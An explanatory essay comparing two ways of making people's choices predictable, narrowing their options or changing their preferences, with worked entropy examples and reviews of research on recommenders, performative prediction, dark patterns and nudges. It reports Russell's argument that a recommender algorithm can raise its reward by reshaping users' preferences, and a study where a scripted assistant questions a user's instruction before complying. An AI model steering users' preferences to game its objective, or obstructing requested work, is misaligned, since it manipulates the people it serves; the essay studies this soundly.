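# Making People Predictable: Restricting Their Options Versus Changing Their Preferences

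## Two ways to make a person's choices easier to predict

A person's choice depends on their options and their preferences, so restricting the options or changing the preferences can make the choice easier to predict. Governments, parents and companies do both, often without thinking of it as forecasting.

Suppose the managers of a video service such as Netflix want to predict what one viewer, Maya, will watch tonight. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) puts Netflix's American catalogue at about 7,000 films and series, so a random guess would almost certainly be wrong. The managers could narrow Maya's options by cutting the catalogue to ten titles. Even a random guess would then be right about one night in ten, provided she watches something. Or they could narrow her preferences by keeping all 7,000 titles and promoting crime dramas to her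 for a year, until she rarely wants anything else.

The managers could also improve the forecast without changing Maya, by keeping a better record of what she has watched. Steering means improving predictions by changing the people concerned, so it includes both kinds of narrowing but not studying Maya's history. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because the service uses that history to decide what Maya sees next.

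### What a choice depends on

Maya's option set is everything she could choose tonight, including switching the television off. Her effective options are the far fewer ones that she knows about and can take without too much difficulty or expense. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, most users of the Netflix homepage engage with recommendations in the top-left block of 25 titles, and the vast majority of engagement with recommendations falls within the first 100. Users can still find the other titles by searching for them by name.

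Position on the page matters a good deal. The same study estimates that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it, though for any one title out of 7,000 that chance usually starts very small. But much of the apparent influence of recommendations comes from Netflix's knowledge of its viewers. The study compared a user whom Netflix had chosen to receive a recommendation with an average user who did not get it. Exposure alone explained 6.8 percent of the difference in their chances of watching. About half (51.3 percent) came from the chosen user being likelier to watch the title anyway, and the remaining 41.9 percent came from recommendations having a larger effect on the people Netflix chose to receive them.

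The other ingredient is preference. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) is a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Maya prefers X to Y". The simplest formal link between preference and choice is this rule, where B is the option set and ≽ means "at least as good as, in the chooser's view":

C(B) = {X in B : X ≽ Y for every Y in B}

In words, the person picks whatever in B is at least as good as everything else in B. The rule has two inputs, the set and the ranking, and an outsider can change either one. Say Maya ranks crime above documentaries and documentaries above comedy. She will watch a documentary if an outsider either removes crime from B or moves documentaries to the top of her ranking.

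Someone who sees only what Maya watched one evening can't tell whether her options were restricted or her preferences changed. This is a bigger problem on some views of preference than on others. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Philosophers who call themselves mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind, distinct from the act of choosing, so they can describe Maya's tastes directly as changed or unchanged. Someone closer to Samuelson's view needs to see her choose from more than one menu. If her ranking never changed, she will return to the crime dramas when they are put back.

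Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the COM-B model, which explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. Opportunity roughly corresponds to the option set and motivation to preferences, although motivation in the model also includes some beliefs. Capability fits less neatly, but lacking a skill is often like lacking an option. If Maya can't follow the language of a film, it is of little use to her even though it is in the catalogue.

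People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, which it classes as a guilty pleasure. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Meta-preferences can also be about how one's tastes change. For instance, someone may be willing to let a teacher change their tastes but not an advertiser.

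Meta-preferences are hard to see from outside. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) makes this a central complaint about social media feeds. It reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which the probability of a like is multiplied by one, of a comment by three and of a share by ten. The formula adds points for the time a user will probably spend on the post and subtracts points for likely clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. It doesn't measure whether the user is glad to be someone who watches such posts. If Maya spends an hour watching videos and regrets it, the hour still counts in the videos' favour.

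Predictability is how well an observer can forecast a person's choice. The simplest measure is how often the observer's best guess is right. Another is entropy, which measures the observer's remaining uncertainty in bits. Both depend on the observer. Maya's sister may correctly guess how Maya will spend her evening four times out of five, while a new streaming service can't predict it at all.

### Why beliefs are a separate matter

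In this comparison, a preference is how a person ranks options given what they believe about them. Suppose Maya picks a film because she thinks it is a thriller, then switches to another after a friend tells her the first is a musical. Her belief about the film has changed, but her options and preferences have not, since the film is still in the catalogue and she still likes thrillers more than musicals.

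The distinction matters most when the choice is complicated. Choosing between two pieces of candy may require little more than liking one of them, but choosing a degree depends on what a person expects it to lead to and how much they value those results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point in arguing that choices alone cannot reveal everything about preference. Franklin and colleagues draw a related distinction between mental states about what the world is like and those about what it ought to be like.

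True information can make people much more predictable. If commuters learn that the 8:10 train always arrives an hour late, most of them will take the 8:20. Their options and preferences haven't changed, since both trains still run and they still want to get to work, but they are now better at getting there. Information can also make people less predictable. When Maya discovers a category of films she didn't know the service had, it becomes harder to predict what she will watch in the evening.

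Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Hiding an option works by keeping someone ignorant of it, so it is partly about belief, but it belongs with narrowing options because an option nobody knows about is effectively unavailable. Changing the menu can also give people information. In one well-known example, a guest would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves. Adding an option reversed the guest's choice between the two old ones, probably because the guest learned something about the friend from the offer. Recommendations may work this way too. Zielnicki and colleagues treat a recommendation as both making people more likely to consider a title and giving them information about its quality.

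Writers on recommender systems often use the word "preferences" loosely. Ashton and Franklin admit that researchers apply it to beliefs and moods as well as rankings, and call the vagueness tolerable for now. It is less tolerable when we are asking which of the two methods someone has used. If a service introduces Maya to a series with forty episodes, it will be able to predict what she watches next month rather well, but her tastes may be the same as before and she may only have learned that the series exists.

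### Why anyone wants predictable people

Much of the demand for predictability is harmless. A driver meeting another car on a narrow road mainly wants to know which side the other driver will take. Traffic law settles this by penalizing drivers who take the wrong side, which narrows their options. Hardly anyone resents this, because every driver benefits when the others follow the same rule. Shared conventions also make people predictable, but they do it by changing preferences through upbringing. A child who learns to queue usually comes to think that queuing is right and to dislike people who push in, which makes bus stops calmer.

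Commercial forecasts of behaviour differ because they have a price, and the person paying is often not the person whose behaviour is being predicted. An advertiser wants to know who is about to buy running shoes. A streaming company wants to know how much viewing a title would add before it pays for the rights. Drivers can predict each other, but Maya has little idea what the streaming service will show her tomorrow or why. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, made this imbalance a main theme of her Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you* (2019), arguing that companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies.

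Companies do not necessarily want people to be perfectly predictable. A review of Zuboff's work in New Left Review argues that the pursuit of certainty is self-defeating, at least in advertising. Consumers have finite incomes, so each guaranteed sale leaves less money for other sellers. An advertising company does better with predictions that are just good enough for several clients to pay for. This seems right for advertising markets as a whole, though any single client would still want its own sale to be certain.

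### Where the contrast comes from

Zuboff argues that companies moved from predicting behaviour to producing it. They first collected more data, then more varied data. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she writes that they eventually understood that "the surest way to predict behavior is to intervene at its source". In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) names three techniques for intervening: tuning, herding and conditioning. She drew these from interviews with engineers and data scientists.

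Herding is the easiest to classify. It means controlling a person's immediate surroundings to remove alternatives, so it is almost purely a way of narrowing options. Zuboff's example is a car whose engine a company can shut down remotely, leaving the driver little choice but to get out. A software developer described to her a refrigerator that locks because its owner should not be eating. The lock keeps the owner from the food without making them any less hungry.

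Tuning covers subliminal cues and the small design changes known as nudges. Most tuning also counts as narrowing options, if that includes rearranging them, because it changes which options people notice and how easily they can choose them. Some tuning fits neither category well. For example, a "buy" button timed for the end of a run takes advantage of the runner's good mood, but it removes no options and probably creates no lasting preference.

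Tuning also doesn't always make people more predictable. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that getting even 5 percent of people to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done counts as making people do things. That may be true, but this kind of influence can make individuals harder to predict. Suppose a cue raises the share of shoppers who buy a product from 30 to 35 percent. The company's best guess about any one shopper is still that they won't buy, and that guess is now wrong 35 percent of the time instead of 30.

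Conditioning comes from the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who rewarded animals for particular actions until they performed them reliably. Zuboff describes apps that deliver praise and rewards on a schedule for the same purpose. This is the closest of her techniques to narrowing preferences, since a person who is repeatedly rewarded for something may well come to want it. Zuboff might not accept this interpretation, because she insists that this kind of power is concerned only with measurable behaviour, not with people's meanings and motives. A habit can also persist in someone who no longer enjoys it, so whether conditioning has changed what a person wants or only what they do must be established case by case.

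The computer scientist Stuart Russell came to the idea of changing preferences by studying what happens when a machine pursues the goal its designers gave it. The designers of a social media feed reward the algorithm for clicks and expect it to find items that users like, but it can also get clicks by changing users' preferences, even if no engineer intends it to. According to the New Statesman's report of his 2021 Reith Lecture, Russell said the algorithm raises its reward "by making the user more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme preferences are easier to predict. In Ashton and Franklin's restatement, a recommender predicts its users better if it makes them more predictable.

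The argument that an algorithm has this incentive is hard to fault, provided that the algorithm can learn from the later effects of what it shows, but the claim that existing systems act on it needs more support. Ashton and Franklin cite simulations in which the effect appears. A sceptic can reply that changing someone's tastes is difficult, and that an algorithm gains far more by finding what people already like. The Netflix results give the sceptic some support. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing the current system with one that recommends whatever is popular would cut engagement by 12 percent and make viewing less diverse, as we would expect if the current system is good at matching viewers with what they already like. However, they compared algorithms and did not set out to measure whether any viewer's tastes narrow over the years.

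Better forecasts alone cannot settle the dispute. Ashton and Franklin observe that when a system that keeps learning becomes more accurate, it is difficult to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has led them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

Three tests help in judging whether either kind of narrowing is acceptable. The consent test is whether the affected person validly agreed to the influence. The reversibility test is whether, if the influence stops, the person's behaviour returns to what it would have been without it, and how difficult that return is. The mutual-gain test is whether the influencer and the affected person are both better off than they would have been without the influence, and by whose standard. Another question is whether the person is less likely to notice restricted options or changed preferences.

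## How each route reduces uncertainty: a worked comparison

Predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but predicting what people will do often changes what they do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that tells drivers leaving a concert which road is fastest. If enough of them take that road, it stops being the fastest. In contrast, a video service's prediction that Maya will watch a film becomes more likely to come true when the service recommends the film to her.

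Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. But in the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, with a company's predictive model in place of the economist's forecast.

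### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate learning about people from steering them in one equation:

PR(θ) = R(φ,θ) + (R(θ,θ) − R(φ,θ))

φ (phi) is the model the company has been using, and θ (theta) is the model it is considering. R(φ,θ) is the average error θ would make in predicting people as they behave under φ. R(θ,θ) is its average error once people have responded to θ. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the error the company gets after switching. It equals R(θ,θ) because the two copies of R(φ,θ) in the equation cancel. Hardt and colleagues call the equation a tautology.

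The equation is still useful because its two parts fall for different reasons. R(φ,θ) falls when the company learns more about people as they already are. The bracketed part is negative when people become easier for θ to predict, which is steering.

Suppose a service's old model always predicts that viewers will choose a documentary, and is wrong 70 percent of the time. The engineers notice that crime films are more popular and build a new model that always predicts crime. If viewers behaved as before, it would be wrong 60 percent of the time, so learning has cut the error by 10 points. But the new model also changes what viewers see, and soon 80 percent of them choose crime. The performative risk is then 0.6 + (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.2, so steering has cut the error by another 40 points.

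The sum does not depend on how the service got viewers to choose crime. The part in brackets would be −0.4 whether the service cut other films from the menu or made people fonder of crime films. The equation uses a "distribution map", which gives the data that would result from using each possible model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the map assumes no specific mechanism. A company that cares only about its error rate therefore has the same reason to use either route, and will probably choose whichever is cheaper.

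The error can fall even if no one's options or preferences change. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the map in which a model changes only the proportions of two groups among its users. Suppose half of a service's viewers choose crime 80 percent of the time and the other half choose it 40 percent of the time. Guessing crime is then right 60 percent of the time overall. If the less predictable half cancel their subscriptions, the same guess is right 80 percent of the time, though the remaining viewers have not changed.

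### When accuracy pays

Organisations sometimes want their predictions to be wrong. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. Each student who graduates because of the help makes the forecast less accurate.

The incentive is different when someone is selling the forecast. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a ride-sharing company that wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use its app at the wheel. The company makes predictions for a sample of drivers. Over the next week it adjusts its notifications to push each driver towards the predicted figure, and then it shows the insurer how accurate it was. Shmueli and Tafti break down the expected squared error like this:

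error = noise + (average shift in behaviour + bias)² + variance

Bias is the average behavior of drivers of a certain kind minus the model's average prediction for them. If they use the app for 20 minutes a week while driving and the model predicts 30, the bias is −10. The company can eliminate this bias by getting them to use the app for ten more minutes. It can also reduce the noise by making similar drivers behave more alike. Changing drivers' behavior can't fix the variance, which comes from having too little data to train a steady model. Getting drivers to use the app more would make the predictions look better, but it would also make the roads more dangerous, which is the opposite of what the insurer wants.

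Human forecasters can also have an incentive to make outcomes more predictable. Economists and statisticians often pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating their honest probability. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who honestly says 50 percent expects a penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster can raise the event's probability to 90 percent and honestly reports that, the expected penalty falls to 0.09. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does.

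Whether a company would steer people by accident depends partly on how it trains its models. Companies usually retrain on whatever data the last model produced. If the retraining settles, it ends at a "performatively stable" model, which is the best one available for the data it generates itself. That model may be far from the "performatively optimal" one, which has the lowest error after people have responded to it. For example, a service with a full menu might guess crime, check its data and find that crime is still the best guess. It wouldn't learn from that data that a shorter menu would cut the error by two thirds.

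To find that out, the service would have to model how viewers respond or experiment on them, for example with A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. So Russell's worry that an algorithm may change people without any engineer intending it seems to apply more to systems that experiment on their users than to systems that only refit to old data. Shmueli and Tafti single out reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, because it experiments constantly.

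### Why memory matters

The basic theory fits changes in menus better than changes in preferences. Its distribution map is stateless, so the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. This implies that if a service returns to its old model, its viewers return to their old behaviour, which is reasonable if their menu has changed but their tastes haven't.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let people's response depend on how they were already behaving. One of their examples of why this field matters is that users' preferences shift as they interact with recommended items. In one version of their model, behaviour changes by this rule, where d is the pattern of behaviour, t is the round and δ (delta) sets the speed:

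d(t) = (1 − δ) d(t−1) + δ D(θ(t))

Suppose δ is 0.25 and a service's new recommendations would eventually raise the share of crime films from 40 to 80 percent. The share is 50 percent after one round, 57.5 percent after two and about 63 percent after three. If the service then brings back its old recommendations, the share drifts back towards 40 percent, closing a quarter of the gap each round. So the rule can't describe a new taste that lasts after the old recommendations return. The main results of Brown and colleagues have a similar limit, because those results rely on the assumption that behaviour under any one model eventually settles at a point that depends only on that model.

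*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. Representing a permanent change in someone's preferences requires at least that much generality.

The two routes may also differ in speed. A shorter menu takes effect the same evening, but a new taste usually takes longer to form. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the theory doesn't specify how long people take to react. They expect traffic to settle within hours of a new route recommendation, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a bank's model works.

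### Agents that avoid surprise

According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, agents perceive and act so as to minimise surprise. Surprise here measures how improbable an observation was under the agent's own model of the world. An observation with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3. Entropy is the average surprise, so the theory is closely related to the prediction problem.

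According to *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023), an agent can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world, which roughly correspond to learning and steering. When the surprise comes from another person, acting on the world means influencing that person, and the agent can restrict their options or change their preferences, as the video service can. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes agents who make others more predictable by bringing their models of the world closer to the agents' own, and powerful agents who spread scripts and norms that narrow the range of likely behaviour. Norms can work by either route, as traffic fines and the habit of queuing show.

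Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) explain in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* that such agents often need to be curious now to avoid surprise in the long run. An agent in a dark room does better to turn on the light, even if what appears is unpredictable, than to stumble over it later. But Murray-Smith and his colleagues also expect agents to rearrange their surroundings to make life more predictable, and a person and a computer that both work this way to settle into habits that each can predict. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it describes what such agents would do but not how often anyone builds them.

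Active inference represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over the states it expects to be in. A person with a body temperature of 35°C therefore counts as "surprised", even if a thermometer reading had led them to expect it. Since wants and expectations take the same mathematical form, it can be hard to tell whether someone who influences such an agent has changed its preferences or its beliefs.

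Simulations offer some evidence that keeping a partner's strategy stable can work better than studying the partner. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots with two rewards, one for doing the task and one for keeping a partner's strategy the same between encounters. In a driving task, a fast car had to pass a slow one. If the fast car moved into the left lane early enough, the slow driver moved right at the next encounter. Otherwise, the slow driver tried to cut it off. Only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision.

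In another task, a speaker named the robot's destination in a code, and switched to a random new code unless the robot passed close by. The robot learned to detour past the speaker. The researchers gave a rival robot the speaker's current code, but it did worse because the code kept changing. These partners followed simple fixed rules, and Wang and colleagues say that stabilising human behaviour needs further study. The robots also changed only the situations their partners responded to, not the rules they followed, which is closer to changing someone's options than to changing their preferences.

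### Two viewers and four films

A small example makes it easier to see where the two routes differ. Ana and Ben have the same tastes and the same menu: a crime film, a documentary, a comedy and a musical. Their choice weights are 4:3:2:1, and the chance that either of them picks a film is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. The best guess is the crime film, which is right 40 percent of the time. The entropy is the sum of each film's probability times its surprise:

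0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits

Four equally likely films would give 2 bits, so the service knows only a little about what Ana and Ben will watch.

The service removes the documentary and the comedy from Ana's menu. The remaining weights are 4:1, so the best guess is right 80 percent of the time and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. The service leaves Ben's menu unchanged but promotes crime films to him until his weight for the crime film is six times as large, making his weights 24:3:2:1. The best guess about Ben is also right 80 percent of the time, but his entropy is 1.01 bits.

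The entropies differ because, when the best guess is wrong, Ana must be watching the musical, while Ben could be watching any of three films. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only bets on the most likely film, but it would matter to a service that loads films onto a viewer's tablet in advance. Two films cover everything Ana might choose but only 90 percent of Ben's evenings.

The service then restores Ana's full menu and stops promoting crime titles to Ben. We assume Ben's new taste persists. Later, both try rival services with different menus.

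| Situation | Ana (shorter menu) | Ben (changed taste) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any influence | 40%, 1.85 bits | 40%, 1.85 bits |
| Under the influence | 80%, 0.72 bits | 80%, 1.01 bits |
| Full menu restored | 40%, 1.85 bits | 80%, 1.01 bits |
| Rival without the musical | 44%, 1.53 bits | 83%, 0.83 bits |
| Rival without the crime film | 50%, 1.46 bits | 50%, 1.46 bits |

We can't tell Ana from Ben by the best guess alone until the full menu returns. Ana then chooses as she did before, but Ben doesn't. They also differ on a rival's menu of the first three films, where the crime film has 4 of the 9 units of weight for Ana and 24 of 29 for Ben. If the rival has no crime film, Ben's new taste doesn't help predict his choice, so he is exactly as hard to predict as Ana.

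The example assumes that removing a film doesn't affect the ratios between the others, which may not be true of real viewers. Suppose Ana watches the musical on the evenings when she would have chosen the documentary or the comedy. She would then watch the musical 60 percent of the time and the crime film 40 percent, so the best guess would be the musical and the entropy would be 0.97 bits. The shorter menu would still have made her more predictable, but by much less than the service hoped.

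### What each route can guarantee

Even in that case Ana's entropy stayed below 1 bit, the limit for two films. With n options, entropy is at most log2(n), which it reaches when all options are equally likely. The limit is 3.3 bits for ten films and about 12.8 bits for Netflix's 7,000. It doesn't depend on what the person wants, so the service can impose it without knowing anything about Ana's tastes.

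However, removing an option can make someone less predictable even though it lowers the cap. If the service removes the crime film after changing Ben's taste, the chance of guessing his choice correctly falls from 80 to 50 percent, and his entropy rises from 1.01 to 1.46 bits, because the film he strongly preferred is gone. Someone who wants to make people predictable by cutting their options therefore often needs to know what they like, unless the menu is so short that the cap alone makes them predictable.

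The cap also counts only if the influencer controls the whole menu, including the option to refuse. Suppose Ana and Ben can each switch the television off, and give this option a weight of 2. The weights on Ana's shortened menu become 4:1:2, and the best guess is right 57 percent of the time instead of 80. Ben's figure falls only to 75 percent. In theoretical work, Hardt and colleagues find that competition and outside options reduce a firm's performative power, meaning how far it can change people's behaviour, and that this power limits how much accuracy the firm can gain by steering. In one of their models, two competing firms with interchangeable services have no such power. But people in that model adapt to a firm only to get a better result from it, so it leaves out tastes like Ben's, which outlast his subscription.

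A changed preference carries over to other situations, but it never makes the person certain to do anything. Multiplying the crime film's weight by six raised Ben's chance of choosing it to 80 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take a factor of 28.5, and 99 percent a factor of about 149. A one-film menu would make his choice certain, provided he watched something. Changing preferences can also make people less predictable. If the service had instead multiplied the musical's weight by four, Ben's weights would have been 4:3:2:4, and the best guess would have been right only 31 percent of the time.

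The service also can't keep the benefit to itself. A rival that knows about Ben's new taste can predict his choice 83 percent of the time, even though it did nothing to create that taste. A rival could also promote documentaries until their weight rose eightfold, which would make the weights 24:24:2:1 and reduce the accuracy of the best guess to 47 percent. A company with a captive audience therefore has more reason to restrict the menu, while one whose users often go elsewhere has more reason to change their preferences, though this may also help its competitors. If a company can do both, the effects combine. Ben's new tastes and Ana's short menu together give weights of 24:1, so the best guess is right 96 percent of the time.

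Shmueli and Tafti warn that accuracy gained by modifying behaviour may not hold outside the platform, or on it once the same influence stops. Their warning applies to Ana, but not to Ben for as long as his taste lasts. They allow for such lasting effects, but only on people the company has already influenced. If a new customer arrived with weights of 4:3:2:1, Ana's two-film menu would make that customer 80 percent predictable on the first evening, whereas the service would have to start over with the method it used on Ben.

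## How options are narrowed: removal, cost, order and concealment

A service can steer Ana toward crime films without deleting the others. It could charge extra for documentaries, put them three menus deep, list them last, or start a crime film as soon as she opens the app. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, call bans and taxes "hard" interventions because they change the set of choices. Defaults and layouts are "soft" because they leave the set alone and change how people perceive it. The techniques below are ordered roughly from hard to soft.

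| Technique | What changes | How a person can still deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The option is gone | Go elsewhere, or refuse everything on offer |
| Penalty or price | The option costs more money | Pay |
| Friction | The option takes more time or effort | Persist |
| Default | Every option but one requires action | Opt out |
| Low ranking | The option is harder to come across | Scroll or search |
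| Hiding | People don't know about the option | Find out about it first |

Soft techniques can restrict people as much as hard ones, or more. Concealing an option stops anyone who hasn't heard of it from choosing it, whereas a driver can still decide to break a rule and pay the fine.

### Removing, pricing and obstructing

Removal rarely covers every way of getting something. Arad and Rubinstein asked students about a rule that would stop restaurants from serving very fatty food on Wednesdays. A diner who wanted a burger could still eat one at home or wait until Thursday, so the rule would make Wednesday's restaurant orders easier to predict than people's overall diets. Websites can remove an option more completely. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested manipulative designs on people and AI agents, includes a registration form that appears when a user tries to comment on a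 video. The user must register or give up on commenting.

A tax on fatty food, another of Arad and Rubinstein's examples, raises the price of a burger without removing it from the menu. The same tax can amount to a ban for a diner who can't afford the higher price and make no difference to one who can. A forecaster therefore needs to know people's incomes as well as their tastes, unless the price is so high that almost nobody pays it.

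Friction deters people from choosing an option by making it take more time and effort. It is common in "dark patterns", interface designs that steer users against their own interests. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) gives the example of Amazon Prime's cancellation process, which the US Federal Trade Commission has challenged in court. Subscribers can still cancel, but they have to go through several screens to do it.

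Friction can also work in the user's favour. The second experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested designs that made cookies easier to refuse than to accept. Making refusal the default multiplied the odds of consent by 0.47, and obstructing the consent option multiplied them by 0.38. If 80 percent of visitors would otherwise have consented, about 65 percent would consent with the default and 60 percent with the obstruction.

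An AI assistant can create friction just by arguing. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, gave 360 people a pretend $10,000 investment in a startup and had them work with a scripted assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. The lead investor then withdrew money, and the participants decided to pull out too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When the assistant simply wrote it, 88 percent sent it. In four other groups, the assistant first questioned the decision or asked whether the participant wanted its opinion. Only 47 to 61 percent of those groups sent the letter, though any participant could have had it immediately by repeating the instruction.

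The friction also made people harder to predict. The best guess was right 88 percent of the time without friction, but only 53 to 61 percent with it. Friction helps a forecaster when it stops nearly everyone, or when most people didn't much want the option anyway. If it stops about half of them, the forecaster's best guess is about as accurate as chance.

### Defaults

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Here d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, 0.68 means the average person with the default did more of whatever it promoted than about 75 percent of people without it. The results varied a good deal, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding the opposite effect.

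Defaults can also matter less over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that began automatically enrolling new employees in a pension plan, automatically raising their contributions each year, or both. Employees could opt out. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the following year with 55,937 hired in the year before.

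The policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6 percent of income in calculations based on employees' first year, which used the optimistic assumption that 85 percent would accept the automatic increases. The estimate fell to 0.6 percent after Choi and colleagues accounted for what happened later. Employees without the defaults gradually raised their own contributions. Many people left their firms before earning the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42 percent of their pension balances.

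Many employees also turned down the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third, so the best guess was that an employee in these plans would not follow the default. Acceptance was higher, at around 60 percent, among employees in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, so a forecaster can't assume that one plan's rate applies to another.

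Some people may opt out of a default because they dislike the pressure. Arad and Rubinstein asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine a plan that put 8 percent of their salary into savings unless they cancelled it. More students chose to join when the government wasn't involved than stayed in when the government had enrolled them. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a default can lead people to opt out of something they would otherwise have chosen.

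### The dispute over the average nudge

Defaults are one kind of nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008 for ways of presenting choices that influence people without bans or large costs. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so this average may be too high.

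Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for publication bias and got an average effect of 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, such as defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and it was no longer clear whether they had any effect on average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and got an overall average of 0.01.

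Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 percent of the published estimates are positive, and many of them are small. A bell curve centred near zero fits this pattern only if researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired, so the data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

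Replication Index also calculates the average effect among only those nudges whose true effect is positive. It is 0.26 in Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 in the other. However, the positive part of any bell curve has a positive average. If the curve is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, that average is about 0.4, even though half of all nudges backfire. These figures therefore show that nudges differ from each other, but a designer can't conclude from them that a new nudge will probably work. Another Replication Index analysis, which doesn't assume a bell curve, estimates an effect of 0.37 for the positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It is better evidence that some nudges work, but it also leaves out any that backfired.

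The blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless, even with a correction for bias. One of the studies behind the 0.43 figure found that customers ate more when a cafeteria served larger portions. Its effect size was an enormous 3.08, partly because many customers finished their portions, which left little variation in how much they ate. Replication Index points out that the same study's figures for total calories give a more believable 0.80, and questions whether portion size should count as a nudge.

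Tim Kaiser and colleagues pooled 269 earlier meta-analyses covering a wider range of methods, including incentives. According to their summary in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025), the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. They note that small effects can still matter across a large population. That applies to a health ministry, but an effect of that size would barely improve a forecast of what one person will do. A company would learn more from an inexpensive A/B test of its own nudge on its own users.

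### Order on the page and performative power

Order also affects what people choose, as with Netflix recommendations. Hardt and colleagues use such effects to measure how much power a company has over its users. They define performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over every person u in the population U. F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as different homepage layouts. z(u) is what a person does now, z_f(u) is what they would do after action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. E means the expected value, and "sup" picks out the largest result that any of the firm's actions could produce.

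Suppose a service is considering two new layouts. The first would change Ana's weekly viewing of crime films by 60 minutes and Ben's by 20, an average of 40. The second would change each by 10 minutes. The service's performative power is the larger of the two averages, 40 minutes. It would still be 40 if the first layout made Ana watch more crime films and Ben fewer, because the measure counts change in any direction. A firm could therefore have a lot of power over its users without making them more predictable.

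An outsider can't test every possible layout, but testing one gives a minimum estimate of the firm's power, because the firm's most powerful action must have at least as large an effect as the one tested. Hardt and colleagues imagine a page with two slots, where the firm's software scores each item and puts the highest-scoring one first. A small change to the scores would swap the top two items, so the firm could make that swap.

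β is the average change in the chance that a viewer consumes the item that was originally first. The total change in what people consume must be at least as large as the change for that one item, so P ≥ β. The proof assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another consumes, which may not be true if viewers recommend films to each other.

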